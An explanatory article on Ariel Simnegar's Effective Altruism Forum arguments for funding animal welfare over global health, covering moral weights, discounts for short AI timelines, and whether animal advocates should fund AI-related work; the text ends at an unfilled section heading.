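# Ariel Simnegar on advanced AI and the choice among near-term causes

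## Who is Ariel Simnegar, and what is the case for funding animals over global health?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or work can do the most good. Much of the debate within EA is about cause prioritization, or which problem should get the next dollar or hour. Neartermists want to help beings who are alive now or will be in the coming decades, and their main causes are global health and animal welfare. Longtermists give priority to effects on the far future, such as preventing human extinction. Many of them worry most about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

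Ariel Simnegar earns to give, which in EA means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. Simnegar is a quantitative researcher at Walleye Capital, a hedge fund. An older forum profile lists a partnership at AltX, a crypto hedge fund with EA ties, and before that a job as a trading analyst at DRW. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Simnegar is best known for arguing that donors to near-term causes should favor animals over people in poverty. Simnegar did not always hold this view, and recalls once finding other members' concern for chickens rather strange.

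### The 2023 argument

Simnegar (2023), in *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, addressed the large funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and began with the funder's own figures. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that the Against Malaria Foundation, a top pick of the charity evaluator GiveWell, could prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Corporate campaigns, in which advocates press food companies to give up eggs from caged hens, could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years. Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a person's should then conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation.

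Few people do value them equally, so the case for funding animals depends heavily on moral weight, which is how much one unit of an animal's welfare counts against one unit of a human's. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the research group Rethink Priorities $315,500 to study this. Rethink Priorities' team of philosophers, comparative psychologists, entomologists and animal scientists estimated the "welfare range" of various species, meaning the distance between the best and worst experiences open to a member of the species, as a fraction of the human range. For chickens the median estimate was 0.332, with a 5th percentile of 0.002 and a 95th of 0.869. Converting a welfare range into a moral weight requires further assumptions, above all hedonism (only pleasure and pain make up welfare) and unitarianism (equal welfare counts equally, whatever the species).

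Simnegar concluded from these weights that cage-free campaigns are on the order of 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, but did not show the multiplication. Hamish McDoodles, a critic in the comments, multiplied 41 chicken-years affected per dollar by 0.332, then by 0.5 on the assumption that a hen loses half her welfare in a cage, which gives about 6.8 human-equivalent years per dollar. GiveWell's charities save a child for roughly $5,000, or 0.01 years per dollar if the child gains 50 years of life. The ratio is close to 700. McDoodles admitted to making up the one-half figure. Simnegar replied that most plausible values for it give a multiple near 1,000, that the forum writer Vasco Grilo had reached 1,710, and that a precise multiple would have hidden how uncertain the estimate is.

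Now suppose a donor holds that a unit of human welfare matters 100 times as much as an equal unit of chicken welfare, just because it is human. The multiple becomes

1,000 × 1/100 = 10,

and the hens still win by a factor of ten. The sum comes out the same for a donor who thinks pleasure and pain are only 1% of what matters.

However, Simnegar also allowed that the next dollar might achieve only a tenth of what the average past dollar did, which lowers the estimate from 1,000 to 100. Combining that discount with the 100-fold preference produces a tie (1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1). The preference therefore leaves the ranking intact only if returns have fallen by less than a factor of ten.

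Simnegar spent much of the post arguing that discounts of this size are hard to defend. The post cites studies of people living with pain to counter the idea that pain is a trivial part of welfare. In these studies, extreme pain or discomfort cut health-related quality of life by 41%, and patients with chronic musculoskeletal pain would accept a one-in-five chance of death for a four-in-five chance of a cure. Simnegar also considered properties that might justify a huge premium for being human, such as intelligence, speech or creativity, and argued that some people lack each of them, yet nobody would value those people 1,000 times less. Simnegar argued that species membership doesn't justify the premium either, because Danes' suffering would matter just as much if they turned out to descend from another hominid. The pain studies are good evidence that pain greatly affects human welfare, but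 they are not evidence of how bad a cage is for a hen, for which the argument relies on Rethink's estimates.

Simnegar also made the case without the philosophy, arguing that hurting a chicken probably hurts it about a third as much as similar treatment would hurt a person, and that $5,000 can either spare 50,000 hens from serious suffering for a year or give one person a lifetime of love and friendship.

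Open Philanthropy had been spending an average of 17% of its near-term money on animals each year. Simnegar asked it to raise that share over several years until it approached a majority. In a 2019 survey, the average EA leader wanted 12.8% of the movement's resources to go to animals and 10.7% to global health, which gave animals a slight majority of the combined share. If Open Philanthropy disagreed, Simnegar wanted it to publish how much weight it put on pleasure and pain, how much extra weight it gave humans for being human, and what would change its mind.

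### Doubts about the weights

Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, answered that Open Philanthropy estimated the gap between the best marginal opportunities in the two areas to be "within one order of magnitude, not three". It used lower moral weights than Rethink's, assumed a narrower welfare range, and estimated that the marginal animal grant was about a fifth as cost-effective as the historical average. That last difference reduces a 1,000-fold gap only to 200-fold, so the others must reduce it by at least another factor of 20 to bring it within one order of magnitude. Oehlsen declined to give numbers for them. Simnegar asked whether money would move if the estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Oehlsen expected that it would if Open Philanthropy also became confident that it should equalize returns across the two areas, but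 it did not have that confidence.

The researcher Carl Shulman had a deeper objection, which philosophers call the two envelopes problem. Grilo illustrated it with chickens. Suppose there is a 1-in-12 chance that welfare scales with neuron count, so that a human's welfare range is 389 times a chicken's, and an 11-in-12 chance that Rethink's median is right, so that it is about 3 times. If the chicken's value is fixed at 1, the human's expected value is 35, which makes a chicken worth 0.028 of a human. If the human's value is fixed at 1 instead, the chicken's expected value is 0.305. The second estimate is about eleven times the first, though only the choice of unit has changed. Rethink used the human as its unit, and Shulman thought this had largely determined the result in advance.

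The choice of unit has a limited effect on the case for hens. On Grilo's numbers, it reduces the campaigns' advantage of three orders of magnitude by about one. Shulman agreed that the effect is smaller for chickens and becomes enormous for shrimp or flies. Simnegar said in a later comment that there are good arguments for keeping human welfare as the unit. Michael St. Jules, who had worked on the Rethink project, argued for this on the grounds that people value their own experience directly and reason outward from it to other animals. Shulman still preferred animal work to Open Philanthropy's other near-term grants at the margin, because so few others fund it.

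McDoodles wanted to weigh animals by cortical neurons, which makes a chicken's year worth about 1/300 of a person's. The first version of that calculation put global health ahead, but another commenter found a division error, and the corrected version put hens ahead by a factor of seven. Using Oehlsen's figure for marginal grants reduces that factor to 1.4, which is too small to be meaningful given the error bars. Bob Fischer, who worked on the weights at Rethink, regretted having led with point estimates and called them placeholders. He would instead defend the claim that chickens and similar vertebrates are probably within a factor of ten of humans.

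In 2024, the commenter titotal pointed out that Rethink's own cross-cause calculator, on its default settings, puts a generic chicken campaign at only about 35 times GiveWell's bar. Simnegar replied that the tool had appeared two weeks before the 2023 post, that checking it would have been a good idea, and that the gap might come from how heavily Grilo weighted the most intense pain. Simnegar was open to revising the multiple and noted that animals still came out well ahead. They do, but at a multiple of 35 the 100-fold preference for humans does reverse the ranking, since 35 × 1/100 = 0.35.

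### The marginal $100 million

A donor who accepts the weights still needs good projects to fund. Fischer agreed that Open Philanthropy should probably spend more on animals, but had no idea whether another $100 million could be spent well on them right away. Cash transfers to poor households can absorb large sums at nearly constant returns, while returns on animal advocacy may drop steeply as spending grows. Simnegar had foreseen this problem, so the 2023 proposal was to scale up over several years. Simnegar also argued that large new projects could be ten times worse than the chicken campaigns and still beat the human alternatives. Open Philanthropy's program officer for farm animals had spoken of turning down projects that could probably do a lot of good.

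In October 2024 the EA Forum held a debate week on whether an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health. Two days in, Will Howard (2024) described the voting as "pretty one sided" in *What are the strongest arguments for the side you voted against*. In *The Marginal $100m Would Be Far Better Spent on Animal Welfare Than Global Health*, Simnegar (2024) pointed out that Shulman and McDoodles, the sharpest critics of the year before, both favored animals at the margin. Simnegar suspected that Open Philanthropy's private estimates did too, on the weak evidence that Oehlsen had put the gap within one order of magnitude without saying that global health was ahead.

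In 2024, the philosopher Richard Chappell raised a new objection, that saving and enriching human lives may have reliable ripple effects, such as population and economic growth, that sparing hens does not. Simnegar doubted that growth is so reliably good, given that the number of farmed fish has risen nearly tenfold since 1990. One reader found this argument chilling. Simnegar replied that growth is probably good on balance, and that $100 million is about 0.02% of annual American philanthropic spending. If there were trillions to allocate, Simnegar said, much of the money should go to global poverty.

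Simnegar's other reply is better, because it holds even if growth has no downsides. GiveWell looks for the cheapest way to save lives and raise incomes now, and it would be surprising if the same charities also did the most for the long run. As the AI researcher Rohin Shah observed, a donor whose goal was ripple effects would put more into education and less into helping the very poorest. Hardly any global health funder divides its money that way.

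Doubts remained about whether animal groups could use the money well. In the *Discussion thread* (2024) for the debate week, a commenter who had spent several years on corporate campaigns wrote that existing animal groups are not very good at handling the roughly $200 million they already get, and that most of it probably does less good than a gift to GiveWell's charities. The same commenter still voted strongly for animals, because a footnote allowed the $100 million to be spent over any period. *Some reasons for not prioritising animal welfare*, another post from the debate, argues more generally that although trillions of animals may suffer, what matters is how many a donor can realistically help, which in some cases is only thousands. Simnegar's 2024 post does not address this problem. It is the weakest part of the case, since the estimates near 1,000 are for campaigns that advocates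 have already won.

### AI as a comparison

Simnegar's 2023 post uses AI mostly as a precedent. Simnegar noted that Open Philanthropy gave most of its longtermist money to reducing risks from AI in 2017, 2019 and 2021, even though plenty of thoughtful people doubt that AI threatens human survival. Those who take the threat seriously often rate it about ten times as pressing as other extinction risks. Plenty of thoughtful people also doubt that animals count morally, but if animals do count, the advantage of funding them over global health is nearer 1,000 times than ten. Open Philanthropy might say that no controversial cause should get a majority of a budget, but given its AI funding, controversy alone cannot explain a small animal budget. The argument shows only an inconsistency, which a funder could also resolve by giving less to AI.

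Simnegar cited AI a second time in response to the worry that a large animal budget would put off other philanthropists, arguing that Open Philanthropy had backed AI safety, another niche cause, without apparent harm to its influence. A commenter objected that AI risk still concerns what happens to humans, which makes it easier to win support for than the welfare of hens. Simnegar agreed that the analogy was "crude". The concession weakens the claim about donors' reactions but not the point about controversy.

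The 2023 post mentions AI timelines, the estimates of how soon transformative AI will arrive, only once, in a hypothetical. To show that a big funder can still be funding too little, Simnegar wrote that if a shocking breakthrough moved the forecasts up to 2025, Open Philanthropy would be right to spend more on AI risk even though it was already the largest funder. In the comments, Shulman mentioned a contest on AI timelines and risk that Open Philanthropy had sponsored, but only to show that a funder can fund research without adopting its conclusions. Shulman also expected the most important decisions about moral weights to come after AI has helped the sciences of mind mature. The 2024 post names research on digital minds as a longtermist cause, but neither the post nor its comments mention timelines. Nobody in either exchange proposed a timeline discount, which would reduce a program's expected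 value to account for the chance that AI makes it irrelevant before its benefits arrive.

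## Do short AI timelines change the comparison between animal welfare and global health?

Simnegar appears never to have published a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, or a rate at which donors should discount near-term work because of it. How short timelines would affect Simnegar's case for animals therefore has to be inferred from other people's arguments. Simnegar's closest writing on the subject is an April 2023 complaint about which effects charity analysts choose to count.

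*My impact assessment of Giving What We Can* (Grilo 2023) estimated how much good people do by pledging part of their income to charity. Simnegar commented that effective altruists usually judge a charity by the "house rules" of its own cause and leave out considerations from other causes, even ones that could turn a benefit into a harm. Global health analysts, for example, often ignore whether adding people to the world is good. Some donors therefore fund both life-saving programs, which raise the population, and family planning, which lowers it. Simnegar added that analysts in global health and farmed animal welfare often neglect effects on wild animals and the long-term future, either of which could "utterly dominate" the result. Simnegar read Grilo as believing that a proper estimate must include all of these considerations, and urged Grilo to defend that view in a separate post.

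One reply to *My impact assessment of Giving What We Can* illustrated the problem with numbers. If a project's near-term benefit to people is 1 and its other effects are equally likely to be +1,000 or −1,000, the expected total is still 1. But it would be wrong to call the project robustly good, because further research would probably move the estimate far up or far down. Another commenter doubted that any amount of research could determine such effects. Someone also suggested funding projects with as few other effects as possible, such as humane slaughter, which affects little beyond an animal's last moments.

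Simnegar's comment does not mention AI. But estimates for both causes usually also assume that the world will stay recognizable until the benefits arrive. For example, they assume that a child whose life is saved will grow old, and that a food company will keep its promise about hens.

### Why count later effects as zero?

Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West questioned that rule for animals in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025). They mostly think about AI, and spent two or three days on the review after the advocacy group Anima International asked for advice. They expect AI to have changed almost everything about the world by about 2035, though they allow that progress could stall.

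A cage-free pledge depends on a particular company, its customers and a market for eggs, any of which might no longer exist after a transformation. Lizka and West argue that the effects of today's work after that point are so hard to predict that they could as easily be bad as good, so advocates should count them as roughly zero unless they have a specific reason to expect them to last. If McDonald's will honor its pledge for only ten years, advocates should count only the suffering it prevents in that time. Lizka and West also don't accept that the huge stakes of a transformed world justify betting on a tiny chance of improving it, since the bet could just as easily backfire.

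Nobody knows the date of the transformation, so in practice the discount becomes an annual penalty for the chance that a project has become obsolete. An existing cost-effectiveness analysis of Anima International's work in Poland included a curve for the probability that corporate pledges are still relevant, with a median of 37 years. Lizka and West drew a steeper curve to account for AI, which cut the median to 9 years. They called it oversimplified and referred to it loosely as 10% per year. (A strict 10% annual loss would halve a pledge's relevance in 6.6 years, so their curve must fall a little more slowly.)

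If relevance fades exponentially on both curves, the expected number of useful years falls by the same factor as the medians, about four. That would reduce Simnegar's 1,000-fold advantage for hens to roughly 240-fold, before any discount for global health. Lizka and West did not draw this or any other conclusion about global health, because they had set aside comparisons between animal welfare and other causes. Simnegar replied two days after they posted, with questions about funding AI work for animals, but did not dispute or adopt the discount.

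### McDonald's in 2050

Lewis Bollard, who leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on farm animals, thought zero was too low. In a comment on Lizka and West's review, he described six ways the world might look in 2050 and asked whether a McDonald's cage-free pledge would still matter in each. Michael Dickens, another forum writer, later added rough probabilities.

| The world in 2050 | Does the pledge still matter? | Dickens's probability |
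|---|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | No | 65% |
| Humans remain, but eat entirely different food | No | 15% |
| People eat similar food, but no longer want McDonald's | No | Low |
| Radical change, but McDonald's survives | Yes | Low |
| AGI turns out to be about as important as the internet | Yes | Basically zero |
| No AGI | Yes | 15% |

Bollard did not find the first three outcomes obviously more likely than the last three. People have long been attached to cheap, familiar food, and even if McDonald's fired all its staff, it would have no clear reason to drop its egg policy.

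West replied that even the normal-looking futures are probably stranger than Bollard imagined. Companies already use a rise of about 40% in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their pledges, and robot management would give them a stronger excuse. If McDonald's could run without people, someone would probably also soon find something more profitable than battery cages. The replacement might be even crueler, and a pledge about cages would not prevent it. West agreed that pledges should keep most of their value if AGI is only as important as the internet, but pointed out that in some futures without AGI, nuclear war has set science back. West did not hold these views strongly, and mainly argued that advocates should not assume without an argument that a pledge will last.

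Dickens rejected the internet comparison because even the weakest AGI would greatly increase the number of world-class researchers. Most of the 65% in the table's first row is a 50% chance that everyone dies. Michael St. Jules answered that if people survive, most of them will be the same people, and their tastes won't change much in ten years. But St. Jules also saw a problem for Bollard. If automation makes everyone rich, shoppers may pay for cage-free eggs anyway. The pledge would then survive, but the campaigners would deserve little credit for its later effects.

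Dickens still agreed with Bollard that advocates should not discount near-term animal work to zero. Dickens gives even odds of human extinction, but on those numbers the pledge still has a 15–20% chance of mattering in 2050. That is a smaller discount than a flat 10% a year, which would leave only 7% of the pledge's value after the same 25 years.

### What the discount does to the ranking

In a July 2025 comment on Lizka and West's review, Grilo objected to the discount rate. Grilo endorsed the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast of 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and thought an ordinary 3% annual discount was still fine. Grilo then considered donors with shorter timelines. The Shrimp Welfare Project gives producers stunners that make slaughter more humane, and it takes six to eight months to get one running after an agreement. Allowing a year to reach the agreement, benefits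 begin about 1.58 years after a donation. If a stunner would otherwise help for ten years, a donor who ignores everything after year ten would count 84% of the benefit, and one who ignores everything after year five would count 34%. By the same method, they would count 14% or 7% of the benefit of saving someone with 70 years left to live. Grilo used this last calculation to value the effects of human survival on farmland and soil animals, but it also applies to the benefit to the person saved.

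A yearly discount gives similar results. The following illustration is new, and comes from neither Simnegar nor Grilo. If a benefit starts after *d* years and lasts *n* years, and its relevance shrinks by a fraction *r* each year, then

discounted years = (1 − *r*)^*d* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*] / *r*.

The hen pledge in the table uses an invented delay of five years and borrows the 37-year median as its lifetime.

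| Project | Years of benefit | Left at 3% a year | Left at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life saved now | 70 | 29 (42%) | 10 (14%) |
| Shrimp stunning, after 1.58 years | 10 | 8.3 (83%) | 5.5 (55%) |
| Hen pledge, after 5 years | 37 | 19 (52%) | 5.8 (16%) |

With a discount rate of 10% a year, the value of shrimp stunning relative to saving a life rises almost fourfold, while that of the hen pledge barely rises. The discount therefore does more to favor fast projects over slow ones than to favor one cause over the other. Within global health, it would likewise favor pain relief, which works immediately, over schooling, which brings its benefits over decades.

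None of this can overturn a 1,000-fold gap. At 10% a year, delay alone would do so only if the benefits to animals arrived about 66 years later than the benefits to people. Smaller gaps are less secure. If the saved life somehow escaped the discount while the hen pledge kept 16% of its value, a 1,000-fold advantage for animal welfare would fall to about 160, and the 35-fold advantage from Rethink Priorities' calculator would fall to about 5.5. But a fivefold advantage, which would be consistent with Oehlsen's statement that the two areas were within an order of magnitude, would fall to 0.8, putting global health ahead.

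### A saved child may live through the transformation

The benefits of global health work might escape much of the discount. Lizka and West count later effects as zero because the mechanisms that produce them are likely to break. But a child who survives malaria will keep benefiting unless the transformation kills them, and the benefit may grow if AI brings better medicine and more wealth. It doesn't depend on a company keeping its word, which is the kind of specific reason for persistence that Lizka and West ask for. The hens alive today, by contrast, will be dead within a couple of years, and the pledge has to survive to help the hens that replace them.

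Suppose the transformation has a 10% chance of arriving each year, so that the child gets about ten ordinary years first. Suppose also that the child has an even chance of surviving it, and that survivors enjoy another 60 years, each as good as a year now. The expected benefit is

10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 years,

or 57% of the original 70. The saved life now keeps about as much of its value as shrimp stunning does, so the advantage of speed has vanished. It keeps more than three times as much as the hen pledge, which reduces a 1,000-fold advantage for hens to about 270-fold. Extinction itself does little to separate the causes, since it cuts off the child's life and the pledge together. The difference comes from futures in which people survive and today's farming doesn't.

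Global health could still come out ahead if life after the transformation were good enough. Under these assumptions, a survivor would need the equivalent of about 22,000 more years of ordinary life to cancel the 1,000-fold estimate, or about 750 to cancel the 35-fold estimate. A donor who expects AI to bring radical life extension might not find 750 years absurd, but that donor is no longer making a near-term argument. The house-rules problem then applies in full, because the transformed world might instead be bad for the child, or the child's survival might affect many other beings. The donor would also have to ask whether the money could do more by improving everyone's chance of reaching a good future.

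### Which animal projects are fast enough?

Later in 2025, Hazo's *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* covered how long the usual projects take to help animals. Persuading people to eat less beef takes a while to matter, because American beef cattle live 18 to 22 months, so the next year and a half of supply already exists. Chickens raised for meat live only four to six weeks, but producers breed them over several generations, so their numbers also adjust slowly. Building or converting cage-free barns can take months or years. Hazo thought switching to slower-growing, healthier chicken breeds might take longest, because farmers must build up the breeding stock one generation at a time. Cultivated meat was not yet produced industrially and looked too slow to matter on short timelines.

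New equipment can help much sooner. A slaughterhouse can install a gas stunning system, and a hatchery can install a machine that identifies the sex of chicks before they hatch. Slaughterhouses and hatcheries serve many farms, so one installation can affect many animals. Hazo noticed that the more a corporate campaign's pledge surprises the industry, the more credit the campaigners deserve, but the longer producers are likely to need to build what the pledge requires.

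A commenter who works on corporate pledges thought Hazo was too pessimistic. The commenter said breeders have already expanded their stocks of slower-growing chickens, so scaling up now takes more like one or two years, and a farm can convert a barn quickly between flocks. The commenter also pointed out that a chicken's breed affects its welfare much more than the method of slaughter does. At 10% a year, waiting two extra years reduces the benefit by 19%, so a breed reform that lasts as long as a new stunner needs to do only about 23% more good to make up for the wait.

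Short timelines can also favor projects whose benefits don't last. West gave the example of delaying a farm that takes five years to build. If farming will become irrelevant in ten years, a five-year delay is as good as stopping the farm. Grilo objected that the delay prevents the same five years of farming whenever farming ends. They eventually agreed that the delay is worth no more on short timelines, but longer-lasting alternatives are worth less. In West's numerical example, saving five animals a year for ten years helps 50. Saving four a year for as long as farming lasts helps 80 if farming lasts 20 years, but only 40 if it lasts ten.

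Slow projects can still be worth funding. At a discount of 10% a year, a project whose benefits start ten years late keeps 35% of its value, so it still does more good than a fast one if it would do three times as much without the discount. Lizka and West also suggested a cruder rule, ignoring anything that pays off after ten years, which would give the slow project no value at all. Another commenter on Hazo's post argued that even a 30% chance of an imminent AI catastrophe leaves a 70% chance that slower animal work pays off.

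Long plans are also fragile for reasons other than AI. If a plan depends on five independent conditions, each with a 98% chance of holding in any given year, the chance that all five hold for 15 years is only 22%. Donors therefore have some reason to prefer quick results whatever they believe about AI. Grilo already recommended the Shrimp Welfare Project without any AI cutoff, and a donor who agrees can fund stunners without first deciding how soon advanced AI will arrive.

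## Should donors who care about animals fund AI work?

Shrimp stunning can help animals before transformative AI arrives. A donor could instead try to influence how animals fare afterwards, which depends partly on the values of AI developers and their systems. Simnegar had expressed worry about this by May 2024, in a comment about Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays shaped the "rationalist" community around the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and he believes that chickens are not conscious.

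Simnegar argued that this belief about animals does harm. Rationalists are much more likely than committed effective altruists to dismiss animal welfare, or to ignore it because extinction from AI seems obviously more important, and Simnegar attributed much of this to Yudkowsky's influence. Rationalists seldom discuss how AI might affect farmed and wild animals, which make up almost all sentient beings alive today. Yet rationalist culture influences people who may end up steering transformative AI. If those people solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, a lot will depend on whether they want to use AI to help animals.

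The evidence that Yudkowsky caused this indifference is thin. Simnegar's example was a post on fish farming that was received differently on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Rationalists may have liked Yudkowsky's view because they already cared little about fish. Simnegar later made a safer point, that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that chickens are conscious should consider cage-free campaigns a valuable long shot. A 1,000-fold advantage over global health, multiplied by 10%, is still a 100-fold advantage.

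### Money for a new field

On 10 July 2025, in a comment on Lizka and West's review, Simnegar announced a plan to give most of that year's donations to AI for Animals, a group building a field around AI and nonhuman welfare. Lizka and West had advised against sending the field substantial funding for now. They had struggled to find promising concrete projects and thought the area might need more attention from researchers first.

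Lizka and West had written that some projects not aimed at animals might do more for animals in the long run than any of the animal projects they considered, and Simnegar asked them which ones and why. Simnegar also asked whether AI for Animals' movement building looked better than work like AnimalHarmBench, which tests whether chatbots' answers risk harming animals, and whether anyone was studying the review's open questions about strategy. Simnegar's last question was how advocates for animals and digital minds (possible AI systems or simulated beings whose welfare would matter morally) should divide their resources between influencing the transformed world and aligning AI with human values today.

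Constance Li of AI for Animals replied four days later that the group was changing its name to Sentient Futures. The new name covers all sentient beings and doesn't commit the group to one theory of how to help them. Li said the group was running a wargame to find out how different projects might affect animals as AI advances. Meanwhile, Li was fairly certain that capacity building was a good bet, because a network of talented people with the right contacts could quickly take up any promising project someone identified.

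Li's answer is consistent with Lizka and West's review, which also named flexible capacity as one of the few things that might stay useful both before and after a transformation. But Li was speaking for the group that would receive the money, and spare capacity has little value if no good projects appear. West called the questions good in a reply on 19 July but did not feel qualified to answer them. The questions had made West notice that the review covered only how to prevent harm. A donor who wants to fill the future with happy animals (West's example was maximizing "the expected number of rats on heroin") might need different advice.

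Neither reply covered the division of resources. The review partly answers the first question by suggesting that preventing an AI takeover could matter for animals because it protects biological life in general. Whether that makes ordinary AI safety a good use of an animal advocate's money depends on how well animals would do under an AI that served people.

### Would AI that serves people serve animals?

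Simnegar later expressed doubts about this. Most people don't care much about animal welfare, so Simnegar doesn't expect AI aligned to people to care much either. If it shared society's preference for more wildlife, it might spread wild animals across the galaxy without considering whether that was good for them. Simnegar expects digital minds to be treated "like animals but worse". Simnegar thinks today's chatbots probably aren't conscious, but people put them to work as soon as they became useful and would probably do the same with conscious ones.

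In 2026 writers on the EA Forum debated whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work people do, would go well for animals if it went well for humans. Simon, a biologist with a long-standing interest in AI safety, put the chance at about 30%, thinking mainly of wild animals. Simon expects that a good outcome for people would probably involve an AI with roughly the values of an average person today, which permit a great deal of suffering on farms. If AGI locked those values in, animals could expect little help from later moral progress.

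A different kind of alignment might have avoided this problem. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, a forum writer recalls expecting a decade ago that researchers would build something like "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Such an AI would presumably recognize that factory farming is wrong, even if its makers had never worried about it. The most popular approaches to alignment today have nothing to do with that proposal, and the writer no longer knows what to expect. This strengthens Simnegar's complaint about Yudkowsky, because an AI that copies its makers' present values will also copy their indifference to chickens.

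Farmed animals might do well even under an indifferent AI, if farming them stops making sense. Lizka and West expect some new technology to replace farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?*, which addresses people who expect AI to transform the world soon, adds that few meat eaters like factory farms. Once companies can make delicious meat at scale without suffering, it is hard to see why people would keep the suffering. People who value tradition would be more likely to want cows grazing in open pastures than hens in cages, though pasture takes more land and might cost much more.

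Simnegar partly agrees, and expects AI to speed up cultivated meat, which should greatly reduce the number of farmed animals per person. Simnegar finds it hard to imagine consumers refusing a substitute that costs, say, half as much. In Simnegar's view, people who insist they would stick to farmed meat are mostly defending what is convenient now. This forecast weakens the case for teaching AI about hens. It matters less for wild animals. Lizka and West think people may keep wild animals for sentimental reasons, so they consider these animals the most likely source of animal suffering after a transformation.

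A simple model shows how these beliefs affect the division of resources. Let *p* be the chance that AI goes well for people, and *q* the chance that it then also goes well for animals. Suppose animals gain *G* if it does and lose *B* if it doesn't, and that no animals survive if AI goes badly for people. The expected value for animals is

*p* × [*qG* − (1 − *q*)*B*].

If *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.3 (Simon's figure), and *G* = *B* = 1, raising *q* by one percentage point is worth 0.01 and raising *p* by one point is worth −0.004. Someone who cared only about animals would then fund work to change AI's values but not work to make AI safer for people. However, some of the 70% of outcomes that don't go well for animals may not be terrible. If farming ended and nothing bad replaced it, *B* would be close to zero, and the same increases would be worth 0.005 for *q* and 0.003 for *p*. Most donors also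 care about people, which makes raising *p* more valuable to them.

The two kinds of work also depend on each other. A commenter in another forum discussion divided the problem into learning how to align an AI to any goal and choosing the goal. Most alignment researchers work on the first, and unless they succeed, it makes no difference which goal anyone prefers. Once they succeed, giving the AI concern for animals should be technically easy, but persuading people to allow it may be hard. Likewise, in the model, raising *q* is worth nothing when *p* is zero.

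### Which cause is shorter of money?

Simnegar's main argument for funding animals and digital minds has been that AI safety needs the money less. Simnegar described an AI safety organization with so many interested funders that it would not make a small effort to improve its chances of getting $100,000. The same sum could pay two people at an animal charity for a year, or spare hens a total of one million years in cages. This estimate of ten hen-years per dollar is far more cautious than the 400 implied by the 2023 post. Simnegar still considers earning to give for AI safety very valuable and thinks the field has much less money than it would in an ideal world, but considers other causes more neglected, including work to prevent AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale.

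In a later comment, Simnegar advised people to consider moving some money to animals or digital minds if they rank those causes close to their top AI cause, because those causes will still be "proportionally more neglected relative to AI safety". Simnegar thought the suggestion might be controversial.

The following test uses invented figures. Suppose every doubling of a field's budget achieves the same amount of progress, so the value of the next dollar is proportional to the field's importance divided by its budget. Suppose also that a donor thinks AI work for animals is 80% as important as AI safety.

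| Scenario | AI safety budget | AI-for-animals budget | Value of next dollar to animals, relative to AI safety | The same, if animal projects work a tenth as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $500 million | $5 million | 80 | 8 |
| New money mostly goes to AI safety | $5 billion | $10 million | 400 | 40 |
| New donors favor animals | $1 billion | $200 million | 4 | 0.4 |

A large difference in budgets can easily outweigh a small difference in importance, as Simnegar assumes. But the result also depends on whether the small field has good projects to fund, which Lizka and West doubted. It depends, too, on what "close in priority" means. If the 80% already accounts for how crowded each field is, dividing by the budgets counts neglectedness twice, and the next dollar should go to AI safety.

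The figures also depend on where new money goes. *Predictable Updating About Funding In EA* predicts a large increase in the movement's funding and advises organizations to plan for expansion. Simnegar asked whether the increase would reach animals and digital minds or just global health and AI safety, since the likely donors did not look promising, apart from effective altruists at the AI company Anthropic who care about animals. The reply was that funding for animal welfare would probably grow, but by less than funding for AI safety. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's founders and employees together have tens of billions of dollars, and that a decent fraction of them care about animals, though probably a slightly smaller fraction than among effective altruists generally. Digital minds might appeal to them even more, but they may not know where to give.

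Some AI safety work is also neglected. In April 2026 *stop donating to ai safety research* urged donors to switch from well-funded research charities to underfunded political advocacy. In the US, gifts to 501(c)(3) charities are tax-deductible, while gifts to 501(c)(4)s, which may lobby much more freely, generally are not. *Preparing for a Flush Future* explains why 501(c)(4)s may stay short of money. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts only to 501(c)(3)s, at three dollars for each dollar from early employees, and the OpenAI Foundation seems unlikely to fund 501(c)(4)s at all. Some advocacy groups may also not want Coefficient Giving to provide most of their money. An early Anthropic employee who gives a dollar to a matched charity therefore moves four, and should give to an advocacy group instead only if it does at least four times as much good per dollar. Simnegar works at a hedge fund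 and doesn't have that reason to prefer charities.

Simnegar's example of a political opportunity for animals was the fight over "Save Our Bacon", proposed federal legislation that would stop states from imposing their animal welfare rules on farmers elsewhere. It threatens laws such as California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork and eggs from animals kept in very tight confinement. Simnegar gave $10,000 to the American Meat Producers Association, a group of family farmers who already meet such standards and who ran advertisements against the legislation. Simnegar had seen no formal analysis, but had heard estimates from other effective altruists that a dollar to the group did from two to more than ten times as much good as a dollar to an ordinary animal charity. The fight was urgent, and the movement's largest grantmakers can legally give only limited amounts to it.

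Those limits are a good reason for individuals to fund politics, but they also apply to AI politics. So a donor choosing between the two causes should compare the American Meat Producers Association with an AI lobbying group, and AnimalHarmBench with an alignment laboratory. The story of the uninterested AI safety organization is not enough to decide both comparisons.

### OpenAI's rules and the trouble with fixed values

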